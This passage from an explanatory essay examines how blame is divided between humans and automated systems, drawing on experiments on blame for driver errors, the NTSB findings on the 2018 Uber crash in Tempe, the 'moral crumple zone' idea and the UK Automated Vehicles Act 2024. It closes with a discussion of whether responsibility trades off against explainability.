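| Human / machine | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |
| Machine / human | 57 | 73 | 16 | 87 |
| Machine / machine | 68 | 69 | 22 | 81 |

When only the second driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a lower rating for the machine did not force a higher one for the human. Having a human in the car reduced the blame for the machine, but a human second driver received about the same rating whether the main driver was a machine (73) or another human (74).

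The top row is relevant to the clerk's defence. Participants blamed a second driver who failed to correct an error as much as the main driver who made it. They knew that correcting errors was the second driver's job, which fits the comparison with the lifeguard. However, the main driver's error was also a failure to swerve, so this did not purely compare acting with not acting. The second study came closer. In it, a human driving alone received slightly more blame for swerving into a pedestrian (85 points) than for failing to swerve away from one (76 points).

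Awad and Levine ran five studies in all. When both drivers made mistakes, participants always blamed the human more, but the size of the difference varied:

| Study | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|
| 1. Online participants | 16.9 |
| 2. Online participants, with single-driver cars for comparison | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories that looked like newspaper articles | 10.7 |
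| 5. Newspaper-style stories, representative US sample of 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fifth study had the best sample and found the smallest difference, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 points. The third study's result is also less certain than it looks, because Awad and colleagues had reported no effect in that study in 2018, and the published version found one with fewer participants and a simpler regression. People probably do tend to blame the human more, but the tendency may be slight among the general public.

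Awad and Levine worry that juries will put too little pressure on car makers to improve their systems, and suggest national safety rules instead. They accept that hypothetical stories lack the emotional detail and public debate that surround a real crash. They also warn that people may learn not to correct a machine's mistakes, so that the blame falls on the machine. An unsure driver has another reason to hold back, because in the first study's ratings a human second driver received 73 points for a missed intervention and 87 for a mistaken one.

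Later studies have extended these results more than repeated them. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises research in which people blamed drivers even though automation had limited their ability to intervene. People also held occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm. This is consistent with Awad and Levine's second study, in which someone merely sitting in a fully automated car when it failed to swerve still received 33 points. An analysis of social media comments found that people also blamed the automated systems and the publicity about the vehicles.

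### The Uber crash in Tempe

These questions arose in the earlier example from Arizona, where an Uber test car with an inattentive safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains what the car did without input from its driver.

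The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, travelling at 45 miles an hour. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable and relied on the driver to do so. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before, when Herzberg was about four metres away. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, too late to make a difference, so the car in effect followed its default path.

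In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver was on the loop for ordinary driving, which the car did without her, but in the loop for emergency braking in an unavoidable crash, which the car would not do by itself. Uber gave her a very bad combination of roles, because she had nothing to do for 19 minutes and then had to act within seconds. Chiodo and colleagues add that Uber expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, since touching either would switch off the automated driving. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers to one per car less than five months before the crash, while some other companies used two.

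The safety driver had a duty to watch the road, and looking at it would have given her the information she needed to act. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was about 110 metres away when its software detected Herzberg, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop from 45 miles an hour in about 60 metres. A driver who waited for the car's warning could not have stopped in time.

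The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also called long visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That makes the driver's lapse foreseeable, which counts against Uber more than it excuses her. The NTSB doesn't assign blame when it names a probable cause, though, and US law doesn't allow its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

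Volvo's case shows how a later change can relieve the original designer of responsibility. Kacianka (2022), in *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, drew a causal model of the crash in which three chains lead to the collision: one from Uber through the driving software, one from Volvo through the emergency brakes, and one from the safety driver. Kacianka assumes that Uber's choice stopped the emergency brakes from affecting the car's movement, so nothing Volvo did to the brakes could have changed the outcome. Volvo had supplied a car that could brake by itself, and Uber had changed that default. Uber had also designed the driving software it deployed, so it could not pass responsibility for that software to another company.

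The driver and the company faced very different legal consequences. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, and Htin reports that the company settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. This overlooks the settlement, although a settlement is not a finding of fault.

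After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. This doesn't prove that Uber could have written the software earlier, because it drew on lessons from the crash, but the Volvo braking system had come with the car.

### The moral crumple zone

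The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of people like the Tempe driver a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on a system that had given them little practice for this.

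Elish's argument applies only when a person receives more blame than her control over the outcome justifies. The Tempe crash partly fits. The driver was the only person a court punished, but by the NTSB's account she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. Htin would reply that she had this control mainly in theory, because people can't stay alert for long while passively watching a reliable machine. That is generally true, and it is a good reason to hold Uber responsible for relying on such vigilance. It excuses the driver less, because she chose to look at her phone and could at least have put it away.

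Htin's example of social workers who use predictive software fits Elish's argument better, because the workers can't avoid blame by doing their job well. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for the bias if they follow software that discriminates.

The experiments on blame support a modified version of Elish's argument. Participants blamed the machine less when a human was present, but they didn't blame the human much more than they would have if her partner had also been human. A company can therefore benefit from having a human nearby even if she gets no extra blame.

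### Assigning responsibility before the journey

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility before anything goes wrong. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it or its surroundings, ready to intervene immediately. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the vehicle breaks the law while driving itself. If the vehicle signals her to take over, she keeps this immunity until the handover period ends. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

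The immunity doesn't cover everything. For example, the user-in-charge must still make sure the vehicle is insured. The company mostly faces regulatory penalties, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation, rather than prosecution for careless driving. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the 2024 act fully in the second half of 2027.

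The act would not have protected the Tempe driver, because her car needed constant monitoring and so would not have qualified. A person who has to monitor the car keeps a driver's responsibilities. The act prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on the driver to catch its mistakes, but drivers of less capable cars still face the problem Elish describes.

### Does clear responsibility make systems harder to explain?

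Chiodo and colleagues claim that involving humans in an AI system creates an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. If a human answers many questions that affect the result, the system has more possible paths and the outcome is harder to predict. They equate predicting what will happen with explaining what has happened. After a failure, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution led to it, because each question changes how the human sees the case and each answer changes what the software does next. If the human makes only one decision at the end, their role is much easier to identify.

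If more interaction makes a result harder to explain and responsibility harder to assign, then explainability and responsibility decline together. The argument therefore supports a different trade-off, between both of them and the human's influence on the result. Explainability trades off against responsibility only if "explainability" means how much the human can see while she works, which increases with interaction because the software has to show her its intermediate steps. Chiodo and colleagues use the term in both senses.

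People can explain an outcome afterwards even if they could not predict it. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but a slow-motion video can show how the coin came to land on heads. Similarly, a complete log can show the software's prompts, the clerk's answers and what happened next.

We can't always tell from a log what would have happened if someone had answered differently. Suppose the software asks a clerk three yes-or-no questions about an invoice. She answers yes, no and yes, and the software pays a fraudster. To test her third answer, we can change it to no and run the last step again. If we change her first answer, the software may ask new questions that she never saw, and we would have to guess her replies. With 20 questions, there could be 19 replies to guess. Chiodo and colleagues are right that logs don't remove this problem, but it is much smaller for late answers than for early ones.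 The company can reduce it by asking the clerk, or colleagues with similar training, the new questions.

Legal responsibility does not always require an explanation, either. Chiodo and colleagues discuss British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after exposure to asbestos at several employers. Medicine could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made each employer liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the exposure. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers. Under both rules, a court can decide who must pay without knowing whose asbestos caused the disease.

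In the Tempe crash, the driver's role was easy to explain, since she could either let the car drive or take over. Investigators also reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in detail. People still disagree about how much of the responsibility for Herzberg's death was the driver's and how much was Uber's.
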